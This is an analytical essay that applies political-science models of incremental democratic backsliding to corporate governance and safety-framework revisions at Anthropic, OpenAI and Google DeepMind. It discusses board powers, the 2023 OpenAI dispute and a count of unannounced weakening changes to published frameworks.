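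verdict = outcome + η × (outcome − expected outcome)

The term η measures how much relief or disappointment affects a citizen's verdict on the leader. Suppose a citizen's outcome is worth 0.50 if the leader respects the norm. The leader challenges it, and the citizen now expects an outcome worth 0.10. The leader then retreats part of the way, and the citizen ends up with 0.325, which is 0.225 more than expected. If η is 1, that relief is added in full, and the verdict is 0.325 + 0.225, or 0.55. The citizen is worse off than before the challenge but thinks better of the leader.

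When η is small, leaders in the model either respect the norm or attack it as hard as they can. When η is large enough, a middle group challenges the norm and then partly retreats. If citizens' relief did not reward restraint, some of these leaders would have gone further and others would have left the norm alone. The latter can include leaders who personally prefer to keep the norm, if citizens are uncertain enough about the leader's views.

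In Grillo and Prato's model, citizens notice and dislike every loss, and their expectations are correct on average, given what they know. This differs from the common account of shifting baselines as habituation, in which the public gets used to each loss and stops noticing. The pattern to look for is a large threat followed by a smaller loss, rather than a smooth decline.

Grillo and Prato find this pattern in British polls from 2019. When Boris Johnson suspended Parliament for five weeks, 46 percent of the public opposed the move and 30 percent supported it. His net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, fell from −7 percent in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then annulled the suspension, Johnson accepted the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2. In Turkey, Erdoğan's net approval fell from −2.2 percent in March 2019 to −6.6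 in April, during the dispute over Istanbul's mayoral election. He later accepted his party's defeat in the rerun, and by September his net approval had reached +1.3.

Both cases fit the model, but neither establishes relief as the cause. Johnson also reached a new withdrawal agreement with the European Union that October. The Turkish figures reached their low point before the electoral council's annulment of the first vote in May, so the most serious step was not the one that hurt Erdoğan most.

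Relief that a change could have been worse seems less likely to sway a judge or auditor who compares conduct with a written standard, but it could still affect overseers who negotiate over drafts. An overseer who persuades a leader to drop half of a bad proposal may see the result as a success, even though the rule is weaker than before.

### A worked example

This example combines these mechanisms using invented numbers. A check is worth 100 to the person who watches over it, and that person loses 15 in time, reputation or goodwill by objecting. The watcher objects as soon as the expected loss in the check's value exceeds 15. Honest repairs to the check cause the watcher no loss.

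| Leader's move | How the watcher counts the loss | When the watcher objects |
|---|---|---|
| One cut of 100 | The full 100 | At once |
| Ten cuts of 10 | Each cut against the previous version | Never, since 10 is less than 15 |
| Ten cuts of 10 | Total since the original version | At the second cut, when the total is 20 |
| Ten cuts of 10 | Total, with a 50 percent chance that the cuts are honest repairs | At the fourth, because the total must pass 30 |
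| Ten cuts of 10 | As above, with a 50 percent chance that enough others join | At the seventh, because the total must pass 60 |

The two calculations that allow for honest repairs assume that the watcher's suspicion stays at 50 percent however many cuts the leader makes. A series of cuts in the same direction should normally raise it. If an honest reformer is half as likely as a power-seeker to make any given cut, two cuts raise the probability that the leader is a power-seeker from 50 to 80 percent. The expected loss is then 16, and a watcher who can object alone does so at the second cut instead of the fourth. A careful power-seeker can avoid this by making only the cuts that an honest reformer would also make. Suspicion then stays unchanged, as it does in Chiopris and colleagues' model when both types of incumbent propose the same reform.

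Comparing each version only with the last one may be a mistake, but it is correct for a watcher whose objection can undo only the latest cut. That watcher may remember the original perfectly and still find that objecting means losing 15 to recover 10.

Grillo and colleagues summarise a model by William Howell, Kenneth Shepsle and Stephane Wolton that includes this feature. In the model, a leader asks an institutional overseer, such as a legislature, for more authority. The overseer would want the leader to have it in an emergency but not in normal times, and has to answer before knowing which is coming. If the leader and overseer are likely enough to agree later, the overseer accepts a limited expansion. That expansion becomes the starting point for the next request, so a later refusal blocks only the newest increase. Authority grows step by step, even though the overseer sees every request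 and can refuse it.

The overseer in this model is already a professional, so the model doesn't need to be adapted from voters to professionals. It also implies that overseers resist more when they expect to disagree with the leader. For any body that reviews amendments, much depends on whether it can reopen the whole document or only approve or reject the latest change.

### What experiments have found

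For years, the most direct evidence on watchdogs was an experiment with jars of pennies. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) recruited 76 people, 70 percent of them students, to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that it was accurate to within 10 percent. They earned 4 percent of each estimate they approved, but one round in ten was checked, and they lost $5 if they had approved a false figure in that round.

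Across four studies, Gino and Bazerman reported that watchdogs were less likely to object to inflated estimates when the inflation was gradual, partly because they failed to notice it. In one study, participants decided whether to approve estimates of the money in jars that each held about $10. Half saw estimates near $10 for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Both groups saw identical figures in the last six rounds. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents, so participants had little financial reason to decide either way.

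That result is no longer good evidence for the idea. Bazerman stated in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record where their data came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to his entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had the raw data.

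Even a successful replication would have left doubt about what the experiment measured. Participants could not see the true amount, so they may have concluded from the slow rise that such jars hold more than they had thought. By the eleventh round, people in the gradual group who had approved everything had also signed seven false statements, and they may have wanted to be consistent. Real auditors also face pressure to be consistent, but they can usually check last year's accounts.

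The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a related experiment in which Welsh and colleagues gave 73 students either a gradual or an abrupt increase in what they could earn from maths problems. The experiment was about the students' own cheating, so it is more relevant to how a leader slides into misconduct than to whether an overseer would notice.

*Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on democratic erosion itself. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about a hypothetical governor of their state who shared their policy views and, if they had one, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election. The mildest action barred election officials from accepting money from non-profit groups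 that help run elections, and the most severe was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. Separate groups saw the six actions in rising, falling or mixed order of severity, while a comparison group read about controversial but democratic decisions, such as vetoing a bill.

| | Rising severity | Falling severity |
|---|---|---|
| Had voted for removal after the first action | 30% | 52% |
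| Had voted for removal after the second action | 46% | 68% |
| Had never voted for removal after all six | 18–19% | 18–19% |

Starting with small violations gained the governor time, but the advantage disappeared by the end. In the comparison group, 40 percent of respondents never voted for removal, so most did object to a series of modest violations by a politician they agreed with. They may have added up the violations, or each may have waited for one action they could not accept. A mixed order, which began with the third most severe action, protected the governor about as well as an order of steadily increasing severity. Opening with a severe violation clearly hurt the governor, but the experiment gives little evidence that steady escalation offers any special protection.

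Yeung did not compare many small steps with one large one. In an earlier survey, people had rated the mildest action 50 and the most severe 68 on a 0-to-100 scale of harm to democracy, so even the sequence that began with the most severe action began with something far from a coup. The sequence of decreasing severity also wasn't a strict test of Grillo and Prato's model, because the governor never retreated from anything.

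The survey also removed most of the obstacles to objecting. Respondents read a neutral description with no justification from the governor, answered a direct question every time, faced no penalty for voting for removal and did not need to persuade anyone else. The governor also could not abolish the recall. Outside a survey, people may also have to foresee where a mild change could lead, and Clayton finds that citizens are bad at anticipating the power grabs that earlier steps make possible. Professional overseers share one of the advantages of Yeung's respondents, because their job often requires a verdict on each step, but they may have to keep working with the leader afterwards.

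Researchers have tested few of these ideas on such people. Grillo and colleagues classified 37 empirical papers on backsliding, and only 10 dealt with elite overseers, such as courts, legislators and parties. Eight of the 10 relied on observational data, since experiments on elites are hard to arrange. There is good evidence that some voters react slowly to an incremental attack on democracy, but much less evidence about how professionals would react.

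### Why defenders of democracy disagree about alarm

Politicians, judges and activists who follow events closely also disagree about when to act. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, attribute this to "regime uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a government threatens the democratic system and how soon. They divide democracy's defenders into three groups:

- Alarmists see an imminent threat and want extraordinary measures, such as a general strike or an election boycott, before it is too late.
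- Cautioners see some violations but want stronger evidence before they go beyond normal opposition.
- Strategic alarmists see the same threat as the alarmists but stay with normal politics as far as they can, because they doubt that the public would follow them into anything more drastic.

All three appeared in Turkey before the 2010 referendum. Cautioners assessed each of the 26 amendments separately, decided the good ones outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists read the judicial amendments together with the government's earlier partisan appointments and opposed them. Strategic alarmists distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping to reduce polarisation and keep the government on a democratic path. Some yes voters therefore saw no danger while others saw a great deal, and the same is probably true of committee members who approve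 a change without comment.

Confrontation and restraint have each failed somewhere to stop democratic backsliding. Venezuela's opposition tried a coup, a general strike and mass protests in 2002 and 2003, then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature. Turkish opposition leaders later avoided raising alarm and kept telling voters that elections were winnable. Somer and McCoy judge that this may have slowed the backsliding but did not stop it.

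Opponents can come to agree over time, but harm can be done while they disagree. In March 2025, the Democratic leader in the US Senate helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown, which angered many in his party. By late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, Democrats united in threatening a partial shutdown. Weingast's model would predict this, since everyone can see from a shocking public event that others are ready to act. Somer and McCoy also suggest that agreeing on what the threat is may matter more than being right about it. They illustrate their argument with cases but do not test it, so it remains unclear how often oppositions lost because they were divided and how often because they were too weak.

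Those who raise the alarm also need people to believe them. An opposition party that wants office can gain from a false alarm. In a model by Michael Miller that Grillo and colleagues describe, voters who mobilise too readily tempt the party to raise one. *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* (Jelnov and Senkov, 2026) considers an opposition that protests against every restrictive policy, whatever the circumstances. If the leader is unlikely to be a would-be dictator, the risk of such an opposition can leave voters worse off, because its protests no longer reveal which leaders are dangerous. If the leader probably is one, a high chance of constant protest can help voters by deterring the restrictive policy.

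Courts, watchdog agencies and newspapers do not usually want the leader's job, but they face a similar difficulty. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* summarises research by Gulotty and Luo, who model a public that suspects an oversight body of malice. Fair overseers respond by criticising less often, to avoid false alarms. A larger share of the criticism the public hears then comes from malicious overseers, and people are more inclined to dismiss all of it as a witch-hunt. An overseer that stays quiet about ambiguous steps to protect its credibility may therefore have less of it when a clear violation occurs.

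## Who holds executive power in an AI company, and what checks it?

An overseer who distrusts a leader needs some power to act on that distrust. In AI companies, some overseers can veto a decision, while others can only give advice or learn of the decision after executives have made it, though a company can truthfully call all of these arrangements oversight.

The parts of the political model have rough counterparts in a company:

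| In a state | In an AI company | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | Chief executive and senior managers | Similar daily control, but no public mandate |
| Constitution | Corporate charter and safety framework | The charter is legally binding, while the framework is largely a voluntary promise |
| Legislature | Board of directors | The board approves major changes and can also dismiss the chief executive |
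| Courts and watchdog agencies | Safety officers, advisory groups, board committees and trusts | Management appoints some of its own overseers |
| Voters | None | Shareholders vote and employees can quit, but most people affected can do neither |

The next table shows who makes the main decisions at three companies. It uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026. For OpenAI, it uses the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, and the corporate structure adopted in October 2025.

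| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the framework? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes | Staff, with review by the Safety Advisory Group | Staff |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Internal review councils, with unclear final authority |
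| Who handles exceptions? | The officer interprets the policy, and the company reports deviations later | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Unclear |
| Who approves amendments? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Unclear |
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Google's parent company, Alphabet |

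### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's development and deployment plans can go ahead. They send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have decided.

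The RSO is a staff member with unusually broad duties, who approves decisions about models, proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and rules on what the policy means. Because decisions about models require the RSO's approval, the RSO has something close to a veto over them. However, the policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. If refusing approval could cause the RSO to lose the job, that veto is weaker than it would be if the RSO had a fixed term, as some judges do.

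The board and the Trust each have a veto in one situation. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. When this argument, which the policy calls marginal risk analysis, plays "a major role" in a decision, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy gives questions of interpretation to the RSO, so one of the two people making the decision also has a say in whether the argument's role was major enough to require approval. The board receives the report anyway and could presumably challenge that reading, but it might do so after the company had acted.

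The Trust has more control over outside scrutiny than over amendments to the policy. It approves the choice of external reviewers and can request a review of a Risk Report. The board decides on amendments, and the Trust has only a right to be consulted.

Anthropic has no formal procedure for granting exceptions. If the company departs from a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it commits to tracking the change and disclosing it, generally in a later report. Management can therefore make an exception before explaining it. Employees provide some check on this discretion. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and any staff member can report a suspected violation anonymously. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. Roughly once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its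 decisions were good.

The Trust's greatest power, choosing directors, lies outside the safety policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Through a special class of stock, it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a right to elect a number of directors that would grow over time. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust now elects four of seven, although one of those seats requires an additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote.

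The Trust cannot directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors who would then vote him out. Even then, Amodei could remain a director, because shareholders fill the other three seats in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of that vote.

Vacancies can also weaken the Trust's majority. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three directors chosen by the Trust, one chosen by investors, and Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The Trust's fourth seat was empty. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so if the Trust's three directors had opposed the other three, Amodei would have had the deciding vote, unless some other rule kept him out of decisions about his own job. The Trust could fix this by filling the seat.

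Observers disagree about how secure the Trust's position is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and describes the Trust as better suited to good governance than to AI safety. loops notes that the agreement governing the Trust is not public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be excellent judges of whether an institution is well run, but they would probably depend on others to judge whether a weapons evaluation was sound.

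The board has its own safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. The board's nominating committee is less independent. Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on it. Zinner reports that this committee receives advance notice when the trustees appoint a new trustee. The notice doesn't let the committee block the appointment, but it gives a committee that includes a senior executive time to object.

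### OpenAI's board dispute of November 2023

OpenAI had the simplest and apparently strongest check of the three companies. A nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples.

The OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman lasted four days. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Some were loyal to Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned under an initial board of three, of whom only Adam D'Angelo had served on the previous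 board. The reasons for the dispute remain contested, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The episode was not a clear contest between safety and profit. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found a breakdown of trust. It concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although a board could lose confidence in an executive partly over safety information without objecting to a particular product.

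This was an open clash that resembled a coup more than aggrandizement in its speed and visibility, but here the overseers moved against the executive. Weingast's coordination model helps explain why the overseers lost. Everyone at OpenAI knew about the dismissal at once, and employees could see hundreds of colleagues signing the same letter. The directors had made a serious accusation without describing what Altman had done, so people outside the boardroom had no shared reason to defend them.

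The aftermath looks more like the political cases, in which the institution survives and its membership changes. But Altman did not simply choose the new board. One of its members, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss him, the departing directors negotiated the settlement, and Altman did not regain his own seat until the investigation ended in March 2024. The dispute shows that a legal right to remove a chief executive may be of little use if most of the staff will leave with that person. Later directors know this, and it may make them slower to use the power.

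### OpenAI's safety teams and oversight after the dispute

In July 2023, before the dispute, OpenAI had created a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike publicly complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to obtain computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its wider research.

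OpenAI later disbanded two smaller teams. In October 2024 it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI, and moved its members to other groups. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left the company at that time, saying he wanted to work on policy with more independence. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, calling this routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company, and made the team's leader its chief futurist.

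None of these teams could veto a release, so closing them removed expertise and internal critics rather than a formal check. That loss can still matter because an executive can decide more easily after hearing fewer objections. But a company can also improve safety by placing specialists inside product teams, as OpenAI said it was doing. To judge whether the move weakened or improved safety, an outsider would need to know what those specialists worked on afterward and whether anyone acted on their objections.

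Over the same period, OpenAI's formal oversight became stronger in some respects. In May 2024 the board created a Safety and Security Committee, but Altman was one of its members, so he was overseeing himself. After reviewing the company's practices for 90 days, the committee recommended independent governance. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

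OpenAI restructured in October 2025, saying a simpler corporate form would make it easier to raise money for its mission. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Delaware's attorney general obtained conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change. Under those conditions, the safety committee would stay with the Foundation and keep its power to require safeguards or halt a model's release, and the corporation's directors could consider only the mission when deciding safety matters.

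These conditions give the committee a veto that does not depend on management. Independence in practice is harder to judge, because the Foundation and the corporation began with almost the same directors. The exception was Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board. With that much overlap, a dispute between the two boards would require directors to overrule themselves.

The Safety Advisory Group works at a lower level. Company leadership appoints this group of employees, who examine evidence about dangerous capabilities and recommend what to do. Leadership makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies using a panel of outside experts, recommended in July that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group. The recommendation is unsurprising because the Institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI,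 but it correctly assumes that the group's legal role is advisory. Any binding refusal has to come from the board or its committee.

### Google DeepMind's less visible chain of command

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which has no independent shareholders. Google DeepMind's frameworks refer to internal councils that review safety plans, but it is difficult to establish how executives relate to those councils. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could stop a deployment independently of executives, and recommended that the company create an executive risk officer role and commission independent audits.

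Alphabet can replace Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Alphabet's board answers to shareholders, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes. DeepMind once sought a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Hassabis has many people above him, but no known outside body has a specific mandate to protect DeepMind's safety framework.

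This makes aggrandizement harder to detect at Google DeepMind. An analyst can show that Hungary's government captured a court because the court's earlier powers were on record. If outsiders don't know who had the power to refuse a launch last year, they can't show that it has since moved to someone else. Unclear authority may be a weakness in a framework, but it is not evidence that leaders took authority from someone else.

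### Where the comparison breaks down

A company has no electorate that can give its leaders a mandate or take it away. OpenAI's employees briefly acted like one when their support for Sam Altman defeated the board. But they were choosing their own leader and protecting their own jobs and shares, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm had no say.

A company also has no constitutional separation of powers. An AI company's management may create a safety group, choose its members and later close it, whereas a president does not normally create the courts. A company's internal advisers often resemble a presidential advisory panel more than a court. Few political scientists would call it backsliding if a president appointed such a panel and abolished it two years later, even if the panel gave good advice.

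The framework is also the company's own promise, and management may lawfully amend it unless a law or contract fixes its contents. This is probably the strongest objection to the comparison with executive aggrandizement, because calling every revision that weakens a framework an abuse of power would make companies reluctant to publish ambitious plans.

Employees can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and trying to change an organisation from within "voice". Exit can be powerful, as OpenAI's board discovered, because AI researchers are scarce and competitors want them. But it can also help executives if the people who leave are the ones who would have objected. In Chiopris and colleagues' model, overseers who share a leader's goals accept larger changes, so executives may find the next change easier to make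 after their critics leave.

Outside pressure also complicates claims about executives' power. Anthropic explains its current policy partly as a response to competition, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. The company also faces financial pressure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing capacity, fall due within twelve months of September 2026. Amazon and Google hold large stakes without general voting rights, but contracts with suppliers determine when Anthropic receives some of its financing. There is no evidence that any of these companies has used its rights to influence a safety decision. Still, an executive who loosens a rule under this kind of pressure may be losing freedom to act rather than gaining it.

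A defender of the comparison can reply that none of this matters much, because the model requires only a decision-maker, a check that other people rely on, and a lawful way for the decision-maker to weaken it. On this view, elections and constitutions are just the form these things take in a state. The reply is partly persuasive, because people do rely on AI companies' checks. Employees may have joined because of them, and policymakers may have postponed stricter rules. The OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors and the Anthropic Trust's right to elect them are also much harder to dismiss as management's private advice.

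But those three conditions (a decision-maker, a check and a lawful procedure) are too easy to meet. A bank that merges two compliance departments meets all of them, even though the merger may only save on salaries. The comparison is useful only if a stricter test also covers who gains power from the change. It must also leave out the parts of the political theory that depend on voters, such as the leader's popularity and claim to a mandate.

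### What would count as aggrandizement in a company

A reasonable test has four parts:

1. Before the change, some person or body could block, delay or expose a decision by the company's leaders, and people outside the leadership relied on this.
2. The leaders, or people who depend on them, weakened that power through an accepted procedure.
3. The leaders gained discretion as a result.
4. Similar changes affected several checks over time, while the bodies or documents remained in place.

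A company can fail its own safety standards without meeting this test. When Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval in October 2024, it loosened a rule but left the same people in charge of applying it. That would not count as aggrandizement even if the shorter interval had been better. The same revision also dropped the idea of having the board approve evaluations in advance, on the grounds that the best tests changed too often. That gave staff and executives more discretion, so it could count as a step toward aggrandizement, but a single change made for a sensible reason does not establish a pattern.

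Other changes have strengthened the checks on executives. The Anthropic Trust gained power over external reviews in April 2026, and Altman's departure from OpenAI's safety committee made it harder for him to influence its decisions. An assessment of erosion has to include these changes because Stokes's definition requires a substantial decline in accountability, and a company that weakens one check while strengthening another may not meet that standard.

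The founders' new votes at Anthropic are a harder case. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power before, and that the plan was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Before the offering, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected a third. The founders' single special share now gives them a majority in the vote for all three seats. According to Lichtenberg, they lose it if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the share. When most of them cannot agree, the share is voted the way the public shareholders vote.

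The leaders have clearly gained power lawfully, but mainly over shareholders, and the Trust kept its right to elect four directors. Shareholders who want faster growth might have pushed the company to weaken its safety policy, and the founders' votes could help protect the policy from that pressure. It would look more like executive aggrandizement if the founders used those votes, with employees' support, to overrule the Trust after it had tried to stop a release.

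## Have published frameworks been weakened, and could readers tell?

In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, published the first systematic count of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, covering every developer that had released more than one version. If frameworks erode the way democratic checks do, there should be many separate changes, most of them should loosen commitments, and readers should find them hard to notice.

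### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each released only one labelled version. The other seven companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver) had made 19 revisions, 12 of which are in the main count. The count excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual difference, and one other revision each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

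Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version of the framework and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or had moved it to another document. Zhu counted a commitment with no counterpart in the earlier version as an addition. The 12 comparisons produced 710 entries.

A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible for it, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for example, but renumbering a section was not. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. Zhu treated items after "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping one was material, but treated items after "such as" or "e.g." only as examples.

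Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or an announcement post. A change counted as announced if that account alone would tell a reader that this commitment had moved in this direction. If the company named the commitment, or a group that included it, but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. The "silent revision rate" comes in two forms:

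strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision contained 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced three, partly announced five and left out 13. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 86 percent (18 of 21), and the lenient rate is 62 percent (13 of 21). One of the partly announced changes changed how often Microsoft would discuss improving its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", and a reader could not tell from it whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

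### What the count found

Eight of the 12 revisions came with some account of the changes from the company. xAI made the other four without publishing one. In those eight, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 percent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient reading. More than half of the 252 were changes that the company pointed to without explaining, so the strict figure does not mean that companies hid two-thirds of their changes.

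| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
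| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across all 12 revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent. (The rows above add up to 307, a discrepancy in the published tables that makes no practical difference.) In nine of the 12 revisions, companies weakened more commitments than they strengthened. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230, but the share is still 67 percent without them.

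Companies were also less forthcoming about weakenings than about additions or strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 62 percent of additions and 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54).

Governance commitments set out who reviews and approves decisions, which makes them the part of a framework most like a constitution's checks on power. They had 86 material changes, more than any of Zhu's eight other categories, and the highest strict rate (78 percent). Zhu draws no conclusion from the differences between categories and does not report how many of the governance changes were weakenings. These figures are therefore a reason to look closely at governance clauses, but they are not yet evidence that leaders escaped oversight.

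Long announcements did not help readers much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, from which a reader could identify 28 of its 86 material changes. Zhu argues that the number of separate items in a changelog matters more than its length, and contrasts Microsoft's six items with OpenAI's twelve. That comparison is not very convincing, because OpenAI also made twice as many changes, so both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes. Across the eight revisions, the number of items per change had almost no relationship with the strict rate.

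### What the changes look like

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, removed the "2x" and changed the comparison to "historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous handling. The new definition may well be more selective and still be harder for an outsider to check.

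The missing "2x" is weaker evidence of erosion than it first appears. It followed "e.g.", so under Zhu's rule it was only an illustration, and dropping it is not a material change. The new baseline could even make the threshold easier to reach, if progress was slower before 2020. A smaller edit probably matters more. The newer definition covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate development, while the older one also covered a model that could be. Read literally, the newer definition means that a model reaches the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, although the company still sets alert thresholds meant to give earlier warning.

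Google DeepMind's earlier framework also named three internal councils that could approve the company's response when a model came near a threshold, though these names too were only examples, introduced by "such as". In version 3.0, an "appropriate governance function" approves the safety case, the written argument that a model's risks are low enough for release. The earlier framework also assigned one of the councils, the AGI Safety Council, to review periodically how the company was implementing the framework. Version 3.0 assigns that kind of review to unnamed "corporate governance bodies". The council may still be doing it, but an outsider could no longer tell if leaders had given the job to someone more agreeable.

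The other changes in the same revision were mixed. Under version 2.0, the response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", and Google DeepMind's next version has no equivalent sentence. But the company also added a threshold for harmful manipulation and began to require an approved safety case for large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

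OpenAI's changelog for its April 2025 framework lists only some of the commitments the company loosened. It includes a new provision that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at the "high" or "critical" level without comparable safeguards. By Zhu's account, it omits a footnote under which a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the "high" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. It also omits a change to outside testing. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", and only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remains.

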